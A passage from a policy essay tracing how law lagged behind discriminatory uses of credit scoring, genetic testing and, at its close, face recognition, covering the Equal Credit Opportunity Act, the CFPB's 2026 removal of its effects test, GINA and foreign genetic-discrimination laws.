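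In the example, an applicant could use the 11-point gap to challenge the points given for owning a home. The lender would answer that homeowners repay more often. The applicant might still win by showing that a record of paying rent on time predicted repayment just as well and produced a smaller gap.

### Scoring as a cure for prejudice

The dates of these laws do not fit well with the common description of them as the legal response to credit scoring. The 1968 hearings were about credit files, and the 1972 hearings were mostly about lenders' assumptions about women. Prejudice in lending was far older than Fair, Isaac, and the company could plausibly claim that its scoring method reduced it.

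The best evidence for that claim is a statistical study of instalment loans that the economist David Durand published in 1941. One of his formulas required 1.25 points to pass and gave an applicant 0.40 points for being a woman, because women in the sample had repaid better than men. Lenders who turned women away were therefore ignoring the statistics. A score could also treat identical applications alike, whereas two loan officers might not.

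However, removing sex from a scorecard did not necessarily help women. Gary Chandler and David Ewert reported in 1976 that a model without it rejected more of the creditworthy women than a model with it. A low income or part-time job indicated a greater risk in men than in women, but the model without sex penalised both equally. In a scorecard like Durand's, the form of disparate treatment that the 1974 act banned would have favoured women.

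Critics of credit scoring objected to the factors it used. The marketing scholar Noel Capon complained in 1982 that developers would use any factor that correlated with repayment, whether or not the two had a sensible connection. Senator Carl Levin had proposed banning some of these factors in 1979, including an applicant's ZIP code (postal code), but the bill did not pass.

Amoco, an oil company with its own credit card, scored applicants partly on how well other customers in their ZIP code had paid. It rejected a white woman named Cherry, who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, and she sued. In 1980 a federal court accepted that the effects test applied but ruled against her because her figures did not show that the ZIP code ratings disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Amoco paid $200,000 that year to settle federal charges that included its use of ZIP codes.

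| | Secret credit files | Discrimination against women in credit | Discriminatory effects of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 19th century | Older than scoring | 1958 |
| Documented harm | 1968 | 1972 | By 1980 |
| First bill | By 1969 | 1972 | 1979 |
| First state law | By 1969 | By 1973 | General laws |
| First national law | 1970 | 1974 | 1976 (general law) |
| In force | 1971 | 1975 | 1977 |
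| First major enforcement | 1974 | By 1980 | 1980 |
| Main remaining gap | Score itself stayed secret | Intent hard to prove | Proof needs other applicants' data |

For credit scores, the effects test was in force about three years before the Amoco case arose, so the lag from documented harm is about minus three years. The lag from the first use of scores is nineteen years. The early protection came from a general law that Congress had passed for other reasons, and Cherry's defeat shows how hard that law was to use.

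### One score for every lender

Scoring became far more important in 1989, when Fair, Isaac introduced a general-purpose score, now known as the FICO score. Most earlier systems were built for one lender and used the answers on its application form. The new score relied only on a credit bureau's file, so any lender could buy it for any applicant. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages, recommended that lenders use it.

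In the early 1990s Fair, Isaac also began selling insurance scores, which use credit records to forecast claims on car and home policies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover insurance, so each state dealt with these scores separately. Several passed restrictions in 2002, most of which limited how insurers could use the scores. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let insurers use them to set car insurance prices.

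People could not easily see their own scores. When Congress widened access to credit files in 1996, it expressly left scores out. In 2000 the online lender E-Loan showed customers their scores for free until its supplier cut it off. California passed a law that year giving home buyers access to theirs. A 2003 federal law gave everyone a free credit report each year, let people buy their scores, and required mortgage lenders to disclose the scores they used. From July 2011, 22 years after the FICO score was introduced, any lender that refused an applicant because of a credit score had to supply that score for free.

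Congress had also ordered a study of whether credit scores harmed particular groups. The study, which the Federal Reserve published in August 2007, used the credit records of about 300,000 people, matched with Social Security data that included race. It ranked their credit scores from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint. White people averaged 54, Asian Americans 55, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26.

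To test whether credit history was standing in for race, the researchers rebuilt a scoring model using only white borrowers, so that no item on a credit file could gain weight by signaling that a borrower was Black. The rankings of the racial groups hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the original model was not using credit history as a proxy for race. The scores also did not understate how well Black borrowers would repay, since Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score.

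This is good evidence that the scores of that period predicted repayment within each group, which helps a lender show a business need. But a lender that refuses everyone who scores below 30 will still refuse a much larger share of Black applicants, so the disparate impact remains. The study also does not explain the gap, which may partly reflect past discrimination. Such discrimination affects who has savings, and someone with no savings is more likely to miss a payment after losing a job. The study tested models built on credit files, so its result may not carry over to newer models that draw on other data, such as shopping records.

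Newer models also make it harder for lenders to give reasons for a refusal. In the small scorecard, anyone can see which answer lost the most points, but a machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways the lender cannot follow. The CFPB, which took over Regulation B in 2011, issued guidance in May 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that they could not just tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form. Both documents applied a duty that had existed since 1976. In Europe, the main ruling on credit scores came from data protection law.

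### The rule of April 2026

On November 13, 2025, the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule on April 22, 2026 without substantive changes. Since the rule took effect on July 21, the regulation has stated that the act does not provide for an effects test. A neutral factor is still illegal if a lender chose it as a proxy to intentionally treat a protected group differently, so the legality of the ZIP code scores in the Amoco case would now depend on why the company used them.

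The rule also limited the ban on discouraging people from applying to statements, including images. The ban had previously covered acts too, such as keeping branches out of Black neighbourhoods. A third change stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who may join special programmes for underserved borrowers. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the adverse-action rules did not change.

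The legal dispute is about the central phrase of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a law against discrimination covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of the person acting, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act met this test because it forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The CFPB notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase, and compares it to a provision that plainly bans age discrimination in employment. In the justices' view in a 2005 case, that provision did not cover disparate impact, although the paragraph after it did.

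Opponents of the rule rely partly on legislative history. The Senate committee that reported the 1976 amendments wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, naming *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB answers that Congress had chosen the word "discriminate" two years earlier, and that the statutory text outweighs a committee report. But there is also some evidence from 1974, when a House subcommittee dropped a draft definition of discrimination as "any invidious distinction" after a witness warned that it might be read to require intent. The act also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional.

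The closest precedent favours the CFPB's opponents. The Fair Housing Act's separate section on home lending is worded similarly to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and does not mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this section covers disparate impact too. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on a 1979 case in which the justices had interpreted an unclear clause in the light of a neighbouring one about effects. The credit act has no neighbouring clause about effects. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives nearly identical words about lending different meanings in two federal laws.

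Courts have not settled whether the credit act covers disparate impact. One federal appeals court has held that it does, two others have assumed so without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

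The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB argued that fear of liability might deter lenders from trying new methods and might push them to take race into account to even out their results. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no example of a lender doing this, and that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB accepted that some people "may be more likely to be denied credit or to pay higher prices", but expected other federal and state laws to limit the harm.

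The CFPB also expected lenders to save money by testing their models less. One commenter called these positions inconsistent, and the CFPB replied that lenders would save on government examinations in any case. But the objection seems right for most of the claimed savings, because lenders that keep testing to comply with other laws will save little. Lenders that stop testing will be the most likely to harm borrowers without noticing.

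### Lawsuits and state laws

Two fair-lending groups and two private companies sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, over its revised rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. One of the companies, SolasAI, develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB did not follow required procedures. They also dispute whether the acting director was validly appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

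The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it remains in force. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026.

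Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so only Congress or the courts can remove it. The explicit rule for credit existed only in a regulation. That rule lasted 49 years, and the CFPB removed it in about eight months, counting from the proposal to the date the change took effect. It is therefore hard to predict how long a protection will last from its date of enactment without knowing whether it is in the statute itself.

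Borrowers' protection now depends on the kind of loan and where they live. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. That act does not cover credit cards, car loans or most small-business loans. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the credit act, has stopped bringing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

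Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced in guidance that they would continue enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

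Lenders have begun to challenge the state rules as well. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that lenders could comply only by making decisions based on race, which federal law forbids.

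## Genetic testing, 1970 to 2026

Unlike credit scores, which are based on what people have done with money, genetic tests are based on DNA, which people inherit and cannot change. Employers and insurers can use the tests to predict illness in people who are still healthy. This became a public issue in the United States in the early 1970s, when employers and insurers turned away Black Americans who carried the gene for sickle-cell anaemia.

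### Compulsory screening and the first bans

Sickle-cell anaemia is a serious blood disease that develops in people who inherit the sickle-cell gene from both parents. People who inherit the gene from only one parent have sickle-cell trait. These carriers are usually healthy but can pass the gene on. About one Black American in ten to twelve is a carrier, according to Markel's *Scientific Advances and Social Risks*, a history of three screening programmes.

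At that carrier rate, if carriers choose partners at random, both partners carry the gene in one Black couple in 100 to 144. On average, a quarter of those couples' children have the disease, which is one child in 400 to 576, close to the actual rate of one in 400 to 600. There are at least forty carriers for every person with the disease, so when a programme screens everybody, most of the people it identifies are healthy carriers.

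Twelve states and the District of Columbia passed compulsory sickle cell screening laws between 1970 and 1972. New York required a test before marriage for anyone "not of the Caucasian, Indian, or Oriental races", and the District of Columbia's law called the condition a communicable disease. A widely used test could not distinguish carriers from people with the disease. Doctors had no cure and could not yet safely test a fetus, so a positive result gave a family little to act on. In a 1974 survey of 160 physicians, one in seven thought the trait was itself a disease.

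Employers and insurers made the same mistake. Markel reports that carriers lost job opportunities, health and life insurance, and places at the US Air Force Academy. The federal National Human Genome Research Institute describes employers who screened Black workers and denied jobs to carriers, many of them healthy. Neither account estimates how many people this affected. In some places, the law required the test but did not require anyone to keep the result confidential, so it contributed to the harm that later laws had to address.

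Congress dealt with testing first, through the National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act of 1972. The act withheld federal money from states unless their screening was voluntary, but it did not stop employers from rejecting carriers. North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Prohibit Discrimination in Employment* (1975) banned this practice in the state. It was ratified on June 3 and took effect on July 1. It covers every public and private employer, however small, but does not mention insurance.

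Florida followed in 1978, New Jersey in 1981 and Louisiana in 1982. New Jersey's law covered several genetic traits, while the other two covered only sickle-cell trait. Florida also forbids life insurers to refuse people or charge them more because they carry the trait (Florida Senate, *Life insurance; discrimination on basis of sickle-cell trait prohibited*, 2005).

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a general employment discrimination law, may have covered these workers even earlier. Rejecting sickle-cell carriers disproportionately excludes Black applicants, and after *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, employers had to justify practices with that effect. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Genetic Monitoring and Screening in the Workplace* (1990) that such screening could violate Title VII for this reason. But this argument would help only people whose genetic trait is common in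 a protected group. It would not have helped a white applicant with a family history of Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that typically appears in middle age.

### Wisconsin and the early surveys

In 1989 Oregon added "genetic screening", which it did not define, to a law that already restricted employers' use of polygraphs and breathalysers. *Genetic Information and the Workplace* (Rothenberg, Fuller and colleagues, 1997) describes this as the first state law on workplace genetics that was not limited to named traits. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole of human DNA, began in 1990.

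Wisconsin passed a much broader law in 1991. It banned genetic discrimination at work, kept test results from employers, and also covered unions, employment agencies and licensing bodies. A worker could still ask for a test to support a compensation claim or to check for susceptibility to a toxic chemical, but only with written consent. The employer could not penalise the worker for the result. Wisconsin also became the first state to stop health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover.

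The employment law focused on tests and did not cover family history. An employer that could not ask for a Huntington's test might still learn that an applicant's mother had died of the disease, which meant the applicant had a 50 percent chance of having inherited it. New Jersey closed this gap in 1996 by protecting information about inherited characteristics, including information from relatives.

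The geneticist Paul Billings and colleagues published the best-known early survey, *Discrimination as a Consequence of Genetic Testing*, in 1992. They looked for people who had faced discrimination because of a genetic difference rather than symptoms. They wrote to 1,119 professionals in New England, including genetic counsellors and paediatricians, and also appealed for cases through a journal and patient groups. Of the 42 responses, 29 met their criteria. These described 41 incidents, of which 32 involved insurance and seven involved employment.

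The survey was good evidence that genetic discrimination existed, but it could not show how common it was. People with a grievance had more reason to answer than people without one, and nobody knew how many others with similar genes had obtained insurance without trouble. A 1996 survey had the same weakness. In it, 13 percent of respondents from genetic support groups believed that they or a relative had lost or been refused a job over a genetic condition. Louise Slaughter, the congresswoman who had sponsored the federal bill, cites that figure as evidence of need in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (2013).

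In 2007, Karen Pollitz and colleagues gave hypothetical applications to medical underwriters, the staff who assess applicants' health for insurers. In 7 of 92 decisions, the underwriters said they would refuse cover, limit it or charge more because of genetic information. This suggests that insurers did sometimes penalise applicants for genetic information, but far from routinely, at least among those who took part.

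### Two workplace cases

Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research centre in California, tested the blood and urine of new employees for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle-cell trait. Workers sued, claiming that the laboratory had tested them without their knowledge and had singled out Black employees for the sickle-cell test. A district court dismissed the case because it was filed too late. In 1998 a federal appeals court revived the privacy and Title VII claims but rejected those under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the 1990 law against disability discrimination. The parties then settled for $2.2 million.

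Slaughter's account describes the 1998 ruling as a finding that the laboratory violated its workers' privacy, but the court only allowed the claims to proceed. The workers also did not claim that the laboratory had refused anyone a job because of the results. *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory* is therefore clearer evidence of secret testing than of discrimination.

In 2000 Gary Avary, who worked for the railway Burlington Northern Santa Fe, found that it was secretly testing employees for a genetic predisposition to carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist. The employees had complained that their work had caused the condition, and a genetic explanation might have helped the company dispute this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act in February 2001, and the railway agreed to stop the tests that spring. It settled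 for $2.2 million in 2002 without admitting a violation.

Business groups concluded that existing law had worked. In this case it had, but the ADA's protection for healthy people with genetic risks was uncertain. The EEOC had advised in 1995 that the act covered them if an employer regarded them as disabled. In 1999 the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer held a mistaken belief about the person's present limitations. Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who dismisses a woman because her genes make cancer more likely. The employer knows she does not have cancer and can do her job, so it does not hold the kind of mistaken belief the Court required.

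### Thirteen years in Congress

Members of Congress discussed genetic discrimination in 1994 as part of health care reform. Slaughter introduced her first bill in December 1995, when laboratories offered only about 300 genetic tests, most for rare diseases. The bill covered health insurance but not employment. The table tracks this bill and its successors, with votes from the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* and details from Slaughter's account.

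| Congress | Progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 104th (1995–96) | 76 House members cosponsor the bill | No vote |
| 105th (1997–98) | Over 200 cosponsors, but a petition to force a House vote fails | No vote |
| 106th (1999–2000) | Slaughter adds employment to the House bill | No House vote |
| 107th (2001–02) | President Bush supports a ban in June 2001, and security legislation takes over after September 11 | No vote |
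| 108th (2003–04) | Senate passes its bill 95–0 in October 2003 | House bill dies in committee |
| 109th (2005–06) | Senate passes its bill 98–0 in February 2005 | House bill dies in committee |
| 110th (2007–08) | House passes the bill 420–3 in April 2007, and the Senate passes an amended version 95–0 in April 2008 | Law on May 21, 2008 |

Congress enacted part of the original proposal in August 1996, eight months after Slaughter's first bill, when it passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The act stopped group health plans from using genetic information to exclude a member or charge that member more. But an insurer could still raise the price for the whole group, and the ban did not cover people who bought their own policies. The act also did not restrict employers.

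State laws left a different gap, in employer health plans. By January 2008, 34 states had laws on genetic discrimination at work and 48 had some law on health insurers' use of genetic information, according to Roberts. But many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and a federal pensions and benefits law overrides state insurance rules for those employers' health plans. More than half of insured Americans were in such plans, and few people could tell from their state's statute whether it protected them.

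Employers were the main opponents. The US Chamber of Commerce led a coalition with the National Association of Manufacturers and a large association of personnel managers. They argued that the ADA, HIPAA and state laws were sufficient, that careless record-keeping could expose companies to large damages, and that workers might sue over health plans that did not cover a particular genetic condition. Insurers feared that the bill would stop them from recommending useful tests. Slaughter also had to persuade some colleagues that the bill had nothing to do with cloning.

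In response to these objections, negotiators matched the bill's penalties to those in older civil rights laws and agreed to leave life, disability and long-term-care insurance for separate legislation. The House still did not vote on the bill. In the 108th Congress it had 242 House cosponsors, more than the 218 votes needed to pass it if every member voted. The Senate had approved its version unanimously, and the president supported a ban. But Representatives John Boehner and Joe Barton, the Republican chairmen of two of the House committees responsible, did not move the bill forward. In the next Congress, Slaughter let a Republican, Judy Biggert, introduce it instead, but the House again did not vote on it.

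The election of November 2006 was decisive because it gave Democrats control of the House and its committees. The new House passed the bill less than four months after it convened. Slaughter, a Democrat, was not a neutral witness, but the votes support her explanation of what had blocked the bill. A Republican Senate had twice passed a similar bill with no votes against, so the obstacle was not opposition from the whole party. Slaughter did think, however, that some senators had found it easy to vote yes because they knew the House would not act.

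Even then, Tom Coburn, a Republican senator and doctor from Oklahoma, delayed the law by about a year. He blocked a Senate vote because he feared that employers who provided health insurance could face two lawsuits over the same conduct. He also wanted clearer protection for embryos and fetuses. Congressional staff drafted a "firewall" between the bill's insurance and employment parts to prevent double claims, and Coburn let the bill proceed. The House accepted the amended bill 414 to 1.

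### What GINA covers

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide eligibility or premiums, and employers from using it in hiring, dismissal and other decisions about workers. With some exceptions, neither may ask for it. Genetic information includes a person's own genetic tests, relatives' tests and illnesses in the family. The insurance rules took effect in 2009, a year after the president signed the act, and the employment rules followed that November.

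The EEOC brought its first lawsuit under GINA in May 2013. Fabricut, a fabric distributor in Oklahoma, had sent an applicant for a medical examination that included questions about illnesses in her family. The company paid $50,000 to settle that claim and a related disability claim. In 2015, a Georgia jury awarded $2.2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had taken their DNA to find out who was leaving faeces in its warehouse. A legal cap later reduced the amount. GINA applied even though the employer wasn't trying to predict disease, because the law restricts requests for genetic information whatever their purpose.

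Roberts notes that workers cannot bring disparate impact claims under GINA. Suppose a hiring program is never given genetic test results but scores people lower if they attend a clinic for inherited heart disease, and so rejects many healthy people with a genetic risk. That pattern alone would not be enough for a claim. The rejected applicants would have to show that the employer used genetic information, and they might struggle to find out what the program had used.

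GINA also excludes small private employers. It covers only those with at least 15 workers, according to NCRLA's *The 1992 Retaliatory Employment Discrimination Act*, a guide from a restaurant and lodging association. Someone applying to a ten-person firm depends on state law. GINA also does not protect members of the military.

GINA protects people at genetic risk of a disease, but not those with a disease that doctors can already diagnose. An employer that rejects a woman because of a gene linked to breast cancer violates GINA, but if it rejects her because she has breast cancer, she must rely on disability law. Congress strengthened that law four months after GINA, and Roberts notes that the change might have weakened the case for GINA if it had come first. For health insurance, the Affordable Care Act largely closed the gap from 2014 by barring insurers from refusing people or charging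 them more because they were ill.

Before GINA passed, Suter (2001) objected to laws limited to genetic information in *The Allure and Peril of Genetic Exceptionalism*. Suter, a law professor who had trained in human genetics, argued that genetic risks do not differ in principle from other health risks. Such a law would protect a worker with an inherited lung vulnerability but not a worker exposed to asbestos. It would also help poor people and minorities less, because they face more environmental risks.

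*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Hudson, Holohan and Collins, 2008) defended one of GINA's limits with a similar argument, that it would have been unfair to protect people with genetic diseases but not people with other diseases. That is a good reason to treat diagnosed illnesses alike. But, as Suter had argued, it also counts against protecting only people whose *risk* is genetic.

### Why life insurance was different

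GINA does not restrict life, disability or long-term-care insurers. Supporters of this exemption cited adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance than others. Health plans pay many bills over a long period, whereas a life insurer may owe a large sum after only a few premiums.

Suppose ordinary customers have a 2 percent chance of dying during a ten-year policy and each buys $100,000 of cover. Before costs and profit, the insurer needs $2,000 from each. Now suppose one customer in 100 has a gene that raises the chance of death to 20 percent, knows it, and buys $500,000 of cover. If the insurer must charge everyone the same rate, the price of $100,000 of cover rises 43 percent, to about $2,870. Some ordinary customers would then leave, which would raise the price again.

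If only one customer in 1,000 has the gene, the same calculation gives a price of about $2,090, less than 5 percent higher. The strength of the insurers' case therefore depends on how many customers know they have a greatly increased risk and how much extra cover they buy. For rare conditions such as Huntington's disease, a ban should cost other customers little. Insurers could also limit the damage by using genetic results only for very large policies.

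Since July 1, 2020, Florida has forbidden life and long-term-care insurers, which GINA exempts, to refuse cover or set premiums on the basis of genetic information. The law applies to life policies that add disability benefits, but not to disability insurance in general. Insurers may still consider a diagnosis in an applicant's medical records, even if a genetic test led to it. Congress had not passed a comparable national law by December 2026, eighteen years after GINA.

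### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's ban is broader than GINA because it is not limited to particular industries. Senator James Cowan introduced a bill in 2013, and the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act became law in May 2017 against the government's wishes. The Act bars anyone from requiring people to take a genetic test or disclose a result as a condition of a contract or of providing goods or services. *Epigenetic Discrimination* notes exceptions for health care practitioners and researchers. The maximum penalties are a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison. Quebec's highest court found the main provisions unconstitutional in 2018, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld them by five votes to four in July 2020.

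Before the act, insurers routinely refused Canadians life and disability cover because of genetic risk factors or family history, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for Genetic Studies of End-Stage Renal Disease in Canada*. The act protects test results but not family history. An applicant can keep a Huntington's test result private, but an insurer may still ask whether a parent had the disease.

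British insurers agreed to a moratorium on most uses of predictive test results in 2001, and later versions have kept its main terms. Life insurers may ask only for the result of a Huntington's test, and only for policies above £500,000. The agreement is not legally binding. *Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* cites a British study in which carriers of the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 still had difficulty getting insurance after the moratorium began. Family history may explain some of that difficulty, since the moratorium did not cover it.

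Australia's life insurers adopted a similar moratorium in July 2019, generally covering policies up to A$500,000. In September 2024, the government announced that it would replace the moratorium with a law banning the use of genetic test results against applicants. A 2026 review, *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, still described the ban as proposed legislation.

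### The 23andMe bankruptcy

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and proposed to sell its customers' data along with the rest of its business. It had collected DNA from about 15 million customers, many of whom took the test out of curiosity about their ancestry. In 2023, hackers had obtained information about 6.9 million customers.

GINA restricts what employers and health insurers may do with genetic information, but it does not generally stop a testing company from selling it. HIPAA's privacy rules cover health plans, most health care providers and their contractors, and 23andMe was none of these when it sold tests directly to the public. Customers relied mainly on the company's privacy policy, which allowed it to transfer their data in a bankruptcy, and, in some states, on laws regulating such companies.

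In June 2025, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to prevent a sale without each customer's consent. 23andMe's chief executive told Congress that about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data. A non-profit organisation set up by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million in July and promised to keep the existing privacy policy. Senators had introduced a bill in May to restrict the use and sale of genetic data in bankruptcies.

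Nobody showed that an insurer had bought the data or used it to refuse anyone cover, so the case should not count as a documented harm when measuring how far the law lagged. It did expose a weakness in the law. Because relatives share DNA, a customer's data can also reveal something about a brother or daughter who never took a test and so has no data of their own to delete.

### Early by one measure and decades late by another

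Roberts describes GINA as perhaps the first preemptive antidiscrimination statute in American history. Congress had banned discrimination based on race, age and disability after long histories of exclusion, but supporters and opponents of GINA agreed that genetic discrimination was not yet widespread. Opponents called the bill "a remedy in search of a problem", while Slaughter argued that Congress should not wait for thousands of victims.

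Roberts found only three federal complaints before GINA that clearly concerned genetic discrimination. Besides the two workplace cases, there was the case of Terri Sergeant, a manager who lost her job after she was diagnosed with an inherited lung condition. The EEOC supported her claim. Nobody had sued under the state employment laws. A federal advisory committee collected many personal stories in 2004, but some concerned problems other than genetic discrimination. For example, one mother wrote that her son's dental insurer would not pay for the dentures that his genetic disorder made necessary.

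Supporters replied that victims often could not know why an employer or insurer had rejected them. Roberts was unconvinced, because people who do not know they are victims cannot sue under a new law either. That is true of lawsuits, but GINA also limits the genetic information that employers and insurers may request, which can prevent discrimination that applicants would never have discovered.

Congress also had a reason to act whether or not discrimination was common, because fear of it was keeping people from tests and research studies. In one study, a third of women offered a test related to breast cancer refused it, citing possible discrimination. Even a mistaken fear could keep a patient from useful treatment. Roberts acknowledges that GINA could be worth passing if it reassured people.

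The sickle-cell cases are the main difficulty for Roberts's argument. Congress mentioned them in GINA's findings, and Hudson and colleagues list carrier screening for sickle-cell anaemia among the tests that GINA protects. An employer that repeated the practice of the early 1970s would violate the act. Roberts answers that GINA mainly targeted information from modern genetic testing, which few cases had involved. Her description fits tests for cancer genes well, but people with the sickle-cell gene had already suffered the harm that GINA prohibits.

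The table shows the number of calendar years from each possible starting point. It uses 1972 for the early 1970s because the sources do not give an exact date for the first refusal.

| Starting point | Years to GINA's passage (2008) | Years until its job rules applied (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of sickle-cell carriers (1972) | 36 | 37 |
| Billings survey (1992) | 16 | 17 |
| Slaughter's first bill (1995) | 13 | 14 |
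| Discovery of the Burlington Northern tests (2000) | 8 | 9 |
| Widespread use of modern tests to discriminate (not documented by 2008) | Negative | Negative |

1972 is the better starting year for comparing genetic testing with other technologies, because the rule is to count from the first documented harm. Starting in 1992 would omit people whom employers had already turned away over a genetic test. A national law covering all genes took 37 years from 1972, but a sickle-cell carrier in North Carolina had a specific right after about three years, and Title VII may have protected carriers from the start.

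| | Health insurance | Jobs | Life insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 1970s | Early 1970s | Early 1970s |
| Documented harm | Early 1970s | Early 1970s | Early 1970s |
| First bill | By 1991 (state), 1995 (federal) | By 1975 (state), by 1999 (federal) | By 2005 (state) |
| First state law | By 1991 | 1975 | By 2005 (sickle-cell trait only) |
| First national law | 1996 (group plans), 2008 | 2008 | None |
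| In force | 1997 (group plans), 2009 | November 2009 | No national law |
| First major enforcement | No prominent case | 2013 | No national law |
| Main remaining gap | Sale of data by testing companies | Small employers, disparate impact | Most states |

By December 2026, the United States still had no national law against genetic discrimination in life insurance, so the full delay is not yet known. It had reached 54 years counting from 1972, but is shorter if counted from the start of modern genetic testing.

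## Face recognition and other biometrics, 2001 to 2026

Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints and face scans, that can identify a person. A biometric system estimates who someone is, whereas a credit score or a genetic test forecasts what will happen to them. A wrong estimate can get an innocent person arrested or thrown out of a shop, and face recognition software makes more of these mistakes with some groups than with others.

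Illinois passed the best-known American law on biometrics in 2008, ten years before commercial face software's higher error rates for some groups became a public issue. The law requires companies to obtain consent before they collect biometric data, but it does not address differences in error rates between groups.

### How a face becomes a match

A fingerprint system records where the ridges end or split. A modern face recognition system uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to turn a photograph into a list of numbers. Engineers call each of these records a template. The software compares two templates by calculating a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

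The owner of a face recognition system chooses its match threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches between different people but misses fewer genuine matches.

A phone that unlocks by face compares its user's face with one stored template. Police and shops usually compare a face with every face in a gallery, such as a set of mugshots or a list of suspected shoplifters, so each search has many chances to produce a false match.

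A single threshold can produce more false matches for one group if the software tends to give higher scores to photographs of two different people from that group. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible cause is that the developer trained the software on too few photographs of the group.

Suppose a shop's software compares each customer with a watch list of 1,000 people, all from the customer's own group. Scores for two different people from the same group follow a bell curve, with an average of 20 in group A and 25 in group B. Two photographs of the same person score 80 on average in both groups. The standard deviation is 10 in every case.

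With a threshold of 60, a false match in group A requires a score four standard deviations above the average, which happens in about one comparison in 32,000. In group B, it requires a score only 3.5 standard deviations above the average, which happens in about one in 4,300. The table shows the results after 1,000 comparisons per customer.

| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers flagged, group A | 31 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
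| Innocent customers flagged, group B | 208 per 1,000 | 31 per 1,000 |
| Genuine matches missed | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Raising the threshold spares most of the innocent customers, but the shop misses almost three times as many people who are on its list. The ratio between the groups also grows, from about seven to one to about nine to one. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but the shop would first have to sort its customers by race.

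### Pay By Touch and the Illinois law

The computer scientist Takeo Kanade developed the first fully automatic face recognition system in the 1970s. In an early public use in January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl for known offenders. The software reported 19 matches, but the police arrested nobody. They then tried face recognition on the streets of a nightlife district and gave up in 2003 without making an arrest.

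Pay By Touch let shoppers pay by placing a finger on a scanner. It raised $340 million from investors and signed up millions of customers, but was bankrupt by late 2007 and closed in March 2008, according to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2019). Its customers included shoppers at Jewel-Osco grocery stores around Chicago, and concern about what would happen to their data prompted Illinois legislators to act, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2023). An early version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* mentioned Pay By Touch.

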